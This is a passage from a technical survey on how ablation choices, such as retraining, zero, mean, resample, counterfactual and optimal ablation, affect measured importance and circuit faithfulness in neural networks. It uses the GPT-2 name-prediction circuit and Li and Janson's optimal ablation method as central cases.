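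In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out half of an image's patches at random shifted the predictions of an ordinary ResNet-50 towards a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This is an easily seen form of spoofing, because a grid of black squares looks something like a crossword. Removing the least relevant patches first also changed the predictions quickly.

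Training with half the patches missing made the ResNet much more stable. It made little difference to a vision transformer, because Jain and colleagues could remove a patch from that model by leaving out its token without replacing it. Attention heads and neurons can't be removed this way, because leaving out a component's contribution to the residual stream is the same as adding zero.

### What the retrained network learns

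Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one they set out to study. They defend the method with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, a linear model lost accuracy quickly, but with retraining it lost none until they started removing the informative features. They take this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

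However, the 12 features share a large noise term with the other four, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise. The original model did depend on them. A smaller example makes this clearer. Let s be the signal, n the noise, and

- feature 1 = s + n
- feature 2 = n
- feature 3 = s + 2n.

Suppose a model must predict whether s is positive from three features: feature 1 is s + n, feature 2 is n, and feature 3 is s + 2n. Both s and n are independent and normally distributed around zero, with n typically ten times as large as s. If each feature also has a tiny independent error, the least-squares solution is essentially feature 1 − feature 2, which equals s, and it ignores feature 3. Replacing feature 2 with its mean of zero leaves s + n, and accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 53%. A retrained model can compute 2 × feature 1 − feature 3, which also equals s, so its accuracy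 returns to nearly 100%. Retraining shows that the task can be done without feature 2, but it would be wrong to conclude that the original model didn't use it.

A retrained network can also learn from which pixels were removed. If an importance method selects the pixels of an object, the gap left by removing them can reveal the object's shape or position. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier only on masks showing which CIFAR-10 pixels an importance method had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images. This doesn't affect the table above, because its masks were random and so contain no information about the class.

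The shape of the gaps left by deleted pixels affects ROAR's results for importance methods. Hooker and colleagues found that three common methods were worse than random selection at identifying important pixels. Retrained networks still reached 66.75% to 70.38% accuracy on ImageNet after losing the 90% of pixels these methods ranked highest, against 63.53% after losing 90% at random. The networks may have got some of that higher accuracy from the shape of the gaps.

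Rong and colleagues made the gaps left by removed pixels harder to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. This filling moved one method from last to first among four when they removed the most important pixels and retrained. It also made retraining largely unnecessary for ranking the methods. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when they removed the least important first.

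Retraining also changes the surviving components. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, removed half the filters from each convolutional layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 69.91% accuracy. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the data, accuracy was 56.9% when the filters were chosen at random, and 54.3% to 59.3% when they were chosen by six criteria meant to spare the important ones. This alone doesn't show that retraining hides which filters mattered, because random and criterion-based removal also did similar damage in most layers before fine-tuning.

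In a more informative test, they restricted which layers could adapt. Accuracy reached 67% when they retrained every layer and 66.23% when they retrained only the convolutional layers, but only 8% when they retrained only the final, fully connected layers. The recovery therefore came from changes to the remaining filters, and could not be achieved by the final layers adjusting to a damaged input. *Functionality-Oriented Convolutional Filter Pruning* (2018) gives a visual example in which retraining dramatically changes the pattern that one surviving filter responds to.

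Similar changes occur in language models. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports that small models recovered after losing the neurons most important for recognising names of people, places and organisations. Most of the recovery took two rounds of retraining. The concepts had moved to remaining neurons in earlier layers.

Retraining does not always restore accuracy. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), two ResNets that lost the 10% of neurons with the largest weights stayed near chance on CIFAR-10 even after 20 rounds of retraining, but they recovered from losing any other weight band. A failure that persists through retraining is better evidence that the neurons were important than an initial drop in accuracy, although it may also mean that removing them made the network hard to train.

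### Training with parts missing from the start

Researchers can avoid explaining a substitute model by training the original model on inputs with parts missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) do this for text classifiers in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They first question the usual complaint about unfamiliar inputs. If a trained model loses confidence when a researcher replaces some words, the replacement certainly caused the loss, and a model that had been familiar with such inputs would be a different model. They are concerned instead that responses to unfamiliar inputs depend heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights, while people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data.

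In their counterfactual training, each text in a batch appears twice with the same label, once complete and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, this improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets.

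The training also changed which explanations looked good. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues searched for small sets of tokens that would preserve the model's prediction. With only the tokens this search found, ordinary models were on average 1.5 points more confident than with the full text, while models with counterfactual training were 15.4 points less confident. Unfamiliar inputs had apparently made small sets look sufficient, much as joint ablation can make a small circuit look complete. It is uncertain how large this effect was, because the two kinds of model may also use different evidence.

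A variant that needs less compute is to train a separate evaluator on random subsets of the features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, compared one such evaluator with 2,048 models, each trained on a different subset of 11 features. The single evaluator gave slightly lower scores but preserved the overall pattern. Hase and colleagues object that such an evaluator may not reflect the model that performs the task. Their own approach avoids this objection but requires control over training, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

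The closest equivalent for internal components is dropout, which sets a random fraction of units to zero at each training step. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost little accuracy when ablated up to the fraction used in training, but beyond that fraction, those that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly. They suggest that such a network ends up with just enough copies of its information to withstand the dropout. If so, dropout prepares a network for ablation partly by adding redundancy, and it protects least when 90% or more of the components are ablated, as in circuit tests.

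A few studies from 2026 retrain networks after removing internal components, or compare the two procedures. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) retrains only the output layer of a recurrent network. After one pathway was removed, this partly restored performance on a memory task but helped little on a task that requires tracking whether a count is odd or even. The damage was therefore more than a mismatch between the altered states and the output layer, but because the readout is limited, it's unclear whether the information is gone or the readout is unable to decode it.

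*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) compares ablating a component with training a network without it, in models that label each item of a sequence. The results differ by roughly a factor of ten when normalisation pools its statistics along the sequence, because ablation also cuts a path that the component shares with others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also uses random and adversarial masks in training. However, it trains a decomposition of the model's parameters to reproduce the original model's output, so it doesn't replace the model under study with a retrained one.

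## One GPT-2 circuit tested with different replacement values

Retraining produces a different model, so researchers who study circuits usually keep the weights fixed and try to choose replacement values that do little extra damage. The effect of this choice is best documented for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for predicting names. Other researchers have retested that circuit with many replacement values, and their scores vary widely.

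### The task and the original test

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and it was higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

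The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before and pass on where it first appeared. Four others, called S-inhibition heads, use this information to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and three "name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues discovered when they ablated all three name movers together and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

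To test the circuit, they kept its heads running at the token positions where it uses them and mean-ablated all the other head-position pairs, which made up 98.9% of the total. They left all the MLP layers running, so they ablated less than 98.9% of the whole model. In early experiments, the model still did well when they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but it could not perform the task at all when they ablated all the later MLP layers together. They did not investigate whether those layers together do something essential or whether the damage from ablating each one builds up.

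Wang and colleagues rejected zero as an arbitrary replacement value and used averages over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averages over the task's own sentences would have preserved the fact that one name is repeated, which the task depends on. The team averaged within each template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The resulting baseline preserves the grammar and the expectation that a name comes next, but not which names appeared or whether one was repeated.

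With this baseline, the circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. A smaller circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads had a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. It scored better even though Wang and colleagues had good reason to include those heads.

Another of their experiments shows how much the inserted value matters. They replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads together with the heads' outputs on donor sentences, which preserved or changed two signals: which name is repeated, and where it first occurred. The table gives the average logit difference.

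| Signal for the repeated name | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With the position signal correct, a random name lowers the logit difference by 1.10, while the other name in the sentence lowers it by 1.78. A random name mostly removes information, because it matches neither name in the sentence, while the other name supplies evidence for the wrong answer. When both signals are reversed, the logit difference favors the wrong name almost as strongly as it normally favors the right one. The effect of ablating these four heads therefore ranges from a moderate loss to a nearly complete reversal, depending on the donor.

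### Changing one choice at a time

Miller and colleagues identify six choices behind any such test:

- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths from input to output
- the baseline
- the token positions
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or its complement.

They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then retested the name circuit, scoring it by the percentage of the logit difference recovered. A score above 100% means the isolated circuit favors the right name by a larger logit margin than the full model does, and a negative score means it gives the wrong name a higher logit.

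Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. This left intact many connections outside the circuit, such as those to the name movers from heads that record the previous token. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%. This is worse than 87%, because it is nearly 50 points from the full model's score instead of 13.

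It's unclear what caused the overshoot. The ablated connections may normally lower the logit difference, in which case the circuit is missing part of the mechanism. Alternatively, their mean values may raise it by creating a combination of inputs that the name movers don't normally receive. An accuracy score would not have shown the overshoot, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

When Miller and colleagues used donors from the three-name sentences, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern with matched prompts. Replacing the heads outside the circuit lowered the right name's advantage by 1.44 logits in their test, compared with 0.46 in the original, although the two tests also used different prompts. Miller and colleagues' scores were also consistently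 lower when they ablated at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies.

The number of prompts used to compute the mean also affected the score. Wang and colleagues used about seven three-name prompts per template, and the score kept rising as Miller and colleagues used more. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the original 87%. Miller and colleagues suspect a coding mistake, because the public version of the code divides the requested number of prompts among all the templates. They think the score rises because an average over few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards them, while an average over many prompts only removes information.

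The toy network with independent components supports this explanation. If a researcher replaces each of k components with its average over n random donors, the expected squared error in their total is

kσ²(1 + 1/n).

With one donor, the error is 2kσ², the same as for resample ablation. With very many donors it approaches kσ², the error of mean ablation, but with four it is still 25% higher than that. Resample and mean ablation are therefore the two extremes of averaging over donors, and a mean over a few prompts falls between them.

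The score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences of the circuit and of the full model, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. The two methods can give different results because division is not linear. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The ratio of the averages is 100%, but the average of the two percentages, 75% and 300%, is 187.5%. A reviewer of the original paper had raised this issue, and Wang and colleagues replied, incorrectly, that the methods are equivalent because averaging is linear.

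Miller and colleagues call the percentage for each prompt the more natural measure. It shows how much prompts vary, but its average is a poor summary because the percentage is calculated by dividing by the full model's logit difference, which is close to zero when the model barely prefers the right name. If the full model's logit difference is 0.03 and the circuit's is 3, that prompt scores 10,000%. Some prompts scored even higher, probably for this reason.

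Even with every choice held fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points, so extreme prompts don't account for all the variation. Scores were also systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. An average of 87% therefore combines prompts on which the circuit is much too weak with others on which it is much too strong. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which circuits differ most from the full model under resample ablation, and found that the name circuit failed even on some ordinary sentences from its own task.

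### Two circuits that depend even more on the baseline

Miller and colleagues also retested a circuit from a four-layer transformer without MLP layers that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found the circuit, had resampled the heads outside it and got the right answer on 58% of prompts, slightly more than the full model's 56%. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, mean ablation gave much higher scores than resampling. The score also fell sharply when they kept each part of the circuit only at its specified token positions, which suggests that important computation also happens at positions the circuit's description leaves out.

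The sports circuit is a more extreme case. Nanda and colleagues looked for the part of the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. They tested the circuit by mean-ablating the edges outside it. When Miller and colleagues resampled those edges instead, accuracy fell to zero.

The same happens when no circuit is kept. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves about 33% accuracy, which is what guessing among three sports would give, while resampling the whole model gives 0%. Resampling does worse than guessing because every donor prompt names an athlete from a different sport, which supplies a wrong answer. The circuit may therefore carry information about the athlete's sport and still score zero, if the false information arriving through all the other edges outweighs it.

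Miller and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the original claim, which was about where the model recalls the fact rather than about a complete circuit. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both baselines. The choice of baseline therefore affected whether the circuit appeared sufficient, but not whether it appeared necessary.

### A model with a known program

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it's hard to tell which of two conflicting scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr models, which a compiler builds from a written program. One is a tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x. For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

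The model has two layers, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's single attention head. The disputed edge runs directly from the input to that head and supplies positional information. It is needed under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to compare three automatic methods for finding circuits. The first removes edges one at a time, the second trains a mask that switches off as much of the model as possible, and the third estimates importance from gradients. Their answer key listed every edge needed under zero ablation, including the disputed one, but all three methods used or approximated resample ablation. The mask and gradient methods had a second mismatch with the answer key, since they scored nodes and it listed edges. None of the methods fully recovered the supposed true circuit.

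Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to the edges needed under resample ablation and adapted the mask and gradient methods to edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both in this model and in a second one that reverses a sequence. The methods had looked weak because researchers had compared their results with a circuit defined by a different test. The same can happen when a new search method is judged by how well it recovers a published circuit that was found using different replacement values.

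### Measurement error or a different question

The conflicting scores can be interpreted in two ways. A circuit may have a true degree of faithfulness, which some baselines measure badly because they put the model into unnatural states. Miller and colleagues favour the other interpretation, that the baseline helps define the task, so tests with different baselines need not give similar scores. They recommend zero ablation if the task includes predicting that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation if the task is only to choose the right name once the model is already predicting one.

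The Tracr example is strong evidence that some disagreements are of this second kind. Ablating edges instead of nodes also changes the hypothesis being tested, and Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for any circuit described as a set of edges.

But this interpretation doesn't explain every result. Nobody has a hypothesis about what the circuit does when the other heads output their average over exactly four prompts, so the effect of dataset size is better understood as measurement error. The order of averaging changes only how the researcher summarises the outputs, not the task or the model's internal states. And if unnatural inputs to the name movers caused the score of nearly 150%, redefining the task would not make that score reliable.

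Zero ablation is hard to interpret because it both widens the task and makes the internal state less natural. A LessWrong discussion suggests a way to separate these effects. Gross, in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, pointed out that "mean ablation" is an incomplete description unless it specifies the dataset. An average over ordinary web text would also remove the expectation of a name, since most web text doesn't call for one at that point. Joseph Miller, the first author of the retests, agreed. Unlike zeros, this average would preserve the typical output that later components may rely on. If web-text means and zeros gave similar scores, the wider task would be the likely reason that both differ from the original test. If zeros did much more damage, unnatural states would be the more likely reason.

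Gross also asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation to resampling. Miller replied that resampling costs no more, since both methods just insert a stored value, and that it has the disadvantage of pushing the model towards one particular wrong output. Gross then explained that he had been thinking of a more expensive procedure that averages the results over all possible donors. If x stands for the values inside the circuit, y for the values inserted everywhere else and f for the model's output, the three procedures compute

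- mean ablation: f(x, E[y])
- resample ablation: f(x, y) for one random donor
- Gross's procedure: E[f(x, y)].

Gross regards mean and resample ablation as ways to approximate the third with less compute. A single resampled run is noisy, but the average logit difference over many runs approaches Gross's value. Mean ablation has no such noise, but it gives that value only if the output depends linearly on the inserted values. If the dependence were linear, mean and resample ablation would give the name circuit the same average score, apart from chance. The circuit scores lower under resampling, which suggests that variation in the inserted values itself does damage, through nonlinear steps such as attention and normalisation.

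Averaging over every donor would not help the sports circuit, because every donor names an athlete from a different sport and so misleads the model. If donors were drawn without regard to sport, about a third would share the athlete's sport, and even a fully resampled model would be right about a third of the time. The 0% accuracy therefore results from how the researchers paired the prompts and is not inherent to resampling.

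Gross's broader view is that a sufficiently precise question has a correct kind of ablation, and Miller agreed that this was the point of the work. That is a reasonable rule for choosing what information to remove, but many values can remove the same information, and the rule doesn't determine which of them disturbs the model least. Li and Janson address this problem with optimal ablation, and they report smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods find.

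### How circuit papers from 2026 choose a baseline

Circuit papers from 2026 use different baselines, and several use one for their main results and repeat some tests with another. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation for all their circuit evaluations. Li and Subramani use zero ablation, acknowledge that zero is arbitrary, and rerun their main experiments with means taken from corrupted prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues use resampling and treat "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on the method. Miller and colleagues take a similar position.

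*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts models to languages with little training data using circuits, uses mean ablation as its main method and zero ablation as a check. Faithfulness varied more under zero ablation. In a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, keeping only a comparison set of heads with near-zero scores and zeroing the rest gave the highest faithfulness on several languages. But ablating these comparison heads did much less damage than ablating the circuit. The paper suggests that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the others removed interference. In either case, a high score under zero ablation was poor evidence that the model normally relies on the kept heads.

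Some papers use different baselines for different tests. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) measures faithfulness against a corrupted input, but uses zero ablation to test whether the circuit is necessary. The damage in the second test may therefore come partly from the zeros. Its faithfulness score is

|T(circuit) − T(corrupted)| / |T(full) − T(corrupted)|,

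where T is the model's response. Because of the absolute values, a circuit that moves the response just as far in the wrong direction also scores 1.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats its search for backup heads on the name task with zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacements. Its ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four, where chance is 0.5. Ranking the heads by ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero replacement and 0.753 with mean replacement. This is good evidence that the backup heads are not an artifact of the replacement value, although identifying which heads matter is an easier test than reproducing the model's output with nearly everything else ablated.

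*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports much less stable results for such small circuits. It trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests every circuit with replacement values from a corrupted prompt. With mean ablation instead, circuits for the Python documentation task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. In the four-layer transformer, mean ablation had raised scores on the same kind of task, so neither baseline always gives lower scores.

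Circuits from models without the additional training were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of edges was ablated, so the training is not the only cause. The circuits that withstood a change of baseline generally kept most of the model's edges. According to the paper, this is consistent with sensitivity growing as more edges are ablated, as one would expect if replacement errors build up. The comparison isn't a controlled test of that explanation, because circuits that keep more edges also keep more of the information the task needs.

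## Optimal ablation: choosing the replacement that hurts least

Li and Janson use training to find the replacement value, a method they call optimal ablation. They search for the constant output that gives the best performance the model could achieve without any information from the component.

### The definition and its proof

Let M(x) be the model's ordinary output on input x, and let M(x, a) be its output when the value a replaces the normal output of one component. The optimal constant is

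a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where X is a random input from the task and L is the loss measured against the full model's own predictions.

The guarantee behind the method concerns total ablation, which means that the inserted value A, whether fixed or random, is statistically independent of X. No total ablation has a lower average loss than the optimal constant. To prove this, let g(a) be the average loss when a researcher inserts the same value a on every input. Now take a method that inserts a random A. Because A is independent of X, the inputs that happen to receive A = a are an ordinary sample of inputs, and their average loss is g(a). The method's overall loss is therefore the average of g(A), and an average can't be lower than the lowest value that g takes:

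E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*).

For example, suppose resample ablation draws uniformly from three donors, whose outputs would give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 if each were inserted on every input. Resampling then has an average loss of 0.5. Always inserting the first donor's output would reduce the loss to 0.2, and the optimal constant would give a loss of 0.2 or less.

The proof doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation, because the donor depends on x. It extends to joint ablation if a stands for the whole list of inserted values, provided the researcher optimises them all together.

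Li and Janson conclude that when another total ablation has a larger loss gap than optimal ablation, the excess is entirely due to spoofing, since the optimal constant removes just as much information and does less damage. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing, because a component that normally conveys exact information about the input may have no output that later components would treat as "unknown".

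Mean ablation uses the optimal constant if the loss is squared error and the model's output depends linearly on the component's output, with coefficients that are independent of that output. Attention, normalisation and MLP layers all break this linearity, so in a transformer the mean can be far from optimal.

### Results for single components

No formula gives a* for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean output on the task and improve it by gradient descent on small batches of prompts. For attention heads, they fit the constant before the head's output matrix, where it has 64 numbers instead of the 768 in GPT-2 small's residual stream, so it can only change the stream in directions that the head normally writes to.

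They ablated each of the model's 156 heads and MLP layers separately on the name-prediction task. In the table, "counterfactual mean" is the average over prompts with the names replaced.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
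| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the inserted value accounted for about two thirds of the gap under mean ablation and almost nine tenths under zero ablation. These experiments ablated one component at a time, so spoofing can dominate the measurement even before errors build up.

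The rank correlation of 0.907 means optimal ablation ranks the components in much the same order as counterfactual ablation, without needing matched prompts. This is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because counterfactual ablation also inserts false information. The two methods give very similar gaps for a typical component, but the average gap is about eight times larger under counterfactual ablation. A minority of components must therefore do far more damage when given another prompt's names than when given a well-chosen constant.

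### Constants that have to fit one another

A small example shows why joint ablation needs jointly fitted constants. Suppose a model multiplies the outputs of two components, and both output the same value z, which is 0 on half of the inputs and 2 on the other half. The model normally outputs 0 or 4, and the loss is the squared difference between the ablated model's output and the normal output.

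Replacing one component with a constant a makes the model output a × z. Setting a = 2 gives 0 when z is 0 and 4 when z is 2, so the loss is zero. By symmetry, the best constant for the other component is also 2. But replacing both components with 2 at once makes the model output 4 on every input. The squared error is then 16 on the half of inputs where z is 0, so the average loss is 8.

If the researcher fits the two constants together, their product is the model's output on every input. The best fixed output is halfway between 0 and 4, so the constants should multiply to 2, and the loss is 4.

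| Replacement | Loss with one component replaced | Loss with both replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 8 |
| Resample | 4 | 8 |
| Mean | 2 | 5 |
| Optimal constants, fitted separately | 0 | 8 |
| Optimal constants, fitted jointly | – | 4 |

Once both components have lost all information about z, no method can get the loss below 4, the variance of the model's normal output. This minimum is the loss due to deletion. Spoofing adds 1 under mean ablation, and 4 under each of zero ablation, resampling and separately fitted constants. Resampling gives a total loss of 8 whether or not the two components share a donor.

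The separately fitted constants do as badly as zeros because 2 is the right value for each component only as long as the other still carries z. The proof's guarantee therefore doesn't cover constants that are fitted one component at a time and then inserted together.

The example also shows that an individual constant may have no meaning on its own. The pairs (1, 2) and (0.01, 200) are equally good, although neither component ever outputs more than 2. If the constants had to be values the components produce, their product would be 0 or 4, and the loss would be 8 in either case.

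### Finding the circuit and the constants together

In a circuit search, the best constants and the best set of edges depend on each other. Many searches test or score edges one at a time, so using optimal ablation in them would mean fitting new constants for every candidate circuit, which Li and Janson consider impractical. They developed uniform gradient sampling to train the constants and the choice of edges together.

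Each component has a single constant, which every later component receives if its edge from that component is ablated. In GPT-2 small, this requires training 157 vectors, including one for the input embedding, with about 19,200 numbers in total. A separate constant for each edge would require 32,491 vectors and might give the model computational capacity it didn't have. Each component's constant is also the same at every token position after the initial padding token, whose value never changes.

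The algorithm works as follows:

1. Every edge has a probability θ of belonging to the circuit, which starts at about 0.73.
2. For each run, the algorithm draws a coefficient α between 0 and 1 for every edge. The later component then receives α × (normal output) + (1 − α) × (constant), so an edge with α = 1 is intact and an edge with α = 0 is fully ablated.
3. With probability θ(1 − θ), α is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is exactly 0 or 1, with the odds set so that α averages θ.
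4. The model runs with all these coefficients in place, and the algorithm measures the loss against the full model's predictions.
5. For each edge with a fractional α, the algorithm calculates how steeply the loss changes with α, and averages this slope over the runs in the batch where α was fractional. It raises θ if keeping the edge reduces the loss by more than a fixed penalty for each edge, and lowers θ otherwise.
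6. Gradient descent also adjusts the constants, but only through edges with α = 0, because a value that works well in a mixture may be a poor full replacement.
7. After training, the circuit consists of the edges with θ above 0.5. Nearly all the probabilities have moved close to 0 or 1 by then.

The fractional coefficients make it possible to estimate the effect of removing an edge from slopes alone. If everything else stays fixed, the average slope between α = 0 and α = 1 is exactly

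loss with the edge intact − loss with the edge ablated.

Suppose the loss is (1 − α)². Its slope at α = 1 is zero, so a method that used only the slope at the intact model would assign the edge zero importance. The average slope between α = 0 and α = 1 is −1, which reflects the rise in loss from 0 to 1 when the edge is ablated.

This is exact for a single edge but approximate when thousands of edges have fractional coefficients in the same run. At the starting value of θ, about 20% of edges are fractional and 17% are fully ablated, or roughly 6,400 and 5,500 edges in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson assume that the fractional edges interfere little with each other's estimates. This assumption becomes safer during training, because fewer edges are fractional as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

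The algorithm measures each edge's effect while many others are already ablated, which is an advantage for joint ablation. A search that scores edges in the intact model misses any interaction that appears only after several edges are ablated.

The algorithm also works with other baselines. On the name task with counterfactual ablation, it found a circuit with 385 edges and a loss gap of 0.220. ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time, also found circuits with a similar gap, but the smallest had about twice as many edges.

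### Loss gaps of whole circuits

Li and Janson ran the search with four ablation methods and compared the best circuits of each size. For 1,000-edge circuits on the name task, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. For evaluation, they discarded the constants from the search and fitted new ones for every circuit, to compare circuits from different searches on equal terms.

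The proof doesn't guarantee even the comparison with mean ablation, because the means could vary by token position, while the optimal constants had to be the same at every position. Optimal ablation still did better. Counterfactual ablation leaves at least as much information about the input in place as optimal ablation does, so if its gap is larger, the inserted outputs must be causing extra damage.

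The advantage was even larger for smaller circuits. This is consistent with spoofing building up as more edges are ablated, which *Circuit Condensation* also suggests. But trained constants could also have more opportunity to make up for what a small circuit lacks.

Li and Janson support their interpretation with two circuits that researchers had found by hand: the name circuit and one for Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's on the name task and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other baselines, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones had gaps 84–85% lower on the name task and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than.

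They argue that the hand-found circuits probably contain the important components, since people chose them after studying the mechanism carefully, and that a measure that makes these circuits look several times worse than a smaller alternative therefore probably mostly reflects spoofing. This is plausible but not conclusive. If the hand-found circuits omit important connections, as Miller and colleagues' edge tests suggest they might, a good measure should penalise them. Trained constants might also make all reasonable circuits look similar by compensating for what each one omits.

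### What happened when a benchmark fitted each constant alone

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) set up a benchmark for comparing circuit searches across several tasks and models. They included optimal ablation but, citing limited compute, fitted the constants in advance instead of training them together with the choice of edges. They fitted one vector for each component while all the other components ran normally. They minimised the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task's data, whereas Li and Janson minimise the difference from the full model's predictions.

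They then used these vectors in edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each edge as

(normal output − replacement output) × (slope of performance with respect to the receiving component's input).

The benchmark's main score is the average distance of a circuit's faithfulness from 1 across many circuit sizes, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation, whichever baseline had guided the search. They also trained a model with a known circuit. For that model, the score measures how well the method ranks the true edges above the others (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

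| Baseline in the search | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Ranking of true edges in the model with a known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal, fitted separately | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that counterfactual ablation finds the best circuits and that the other two methods perform similarly. They say this was to be expected, because the evaluation also uses counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation came last on the model with a known circuit, where the score avoids this bias because it depends only on the true edges. But that difference is small and comes from a single model, so it isn't enough to reverse the ranking.

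The benchmark didn't test jointly fitted constants, so these results tell us little about them. They do show a weakness of using separately fitted constants to search for a circuit. In the product example, the separately fitted constant for each component is 2. If performance is the model's output, attribution patching multiplies (z − 2) by the slope, which equals z. The product is zero whether z is 0 or 2, so both components score exactly zero, although together they determine the entire output. If the mean were the replacement, each would score 1 on average. A well-chosen constant makes a component look dispensable whenever another component carries the same information, and a search that scores components individually could then discard both.

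### Whether trained constants can create a mechanism

The most serious objection is that training may find constants that make a circuit perform a task in a way the full model never does. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, s + b), where s is −1 or 1 and encodes the answer, and b comes from a component outside the circuit that always outputs −5. In the full model, s + b is always negative, so the neuron always outputs 0. Mean ablation leaves b at −5, so the output is still 0. But if the circuit lacks the model's normal route to the answer, gradient descent could change b to 1. The neuron would then output 0 or 2 depending on s, and the circuit would appear to contain everything needed for the task.

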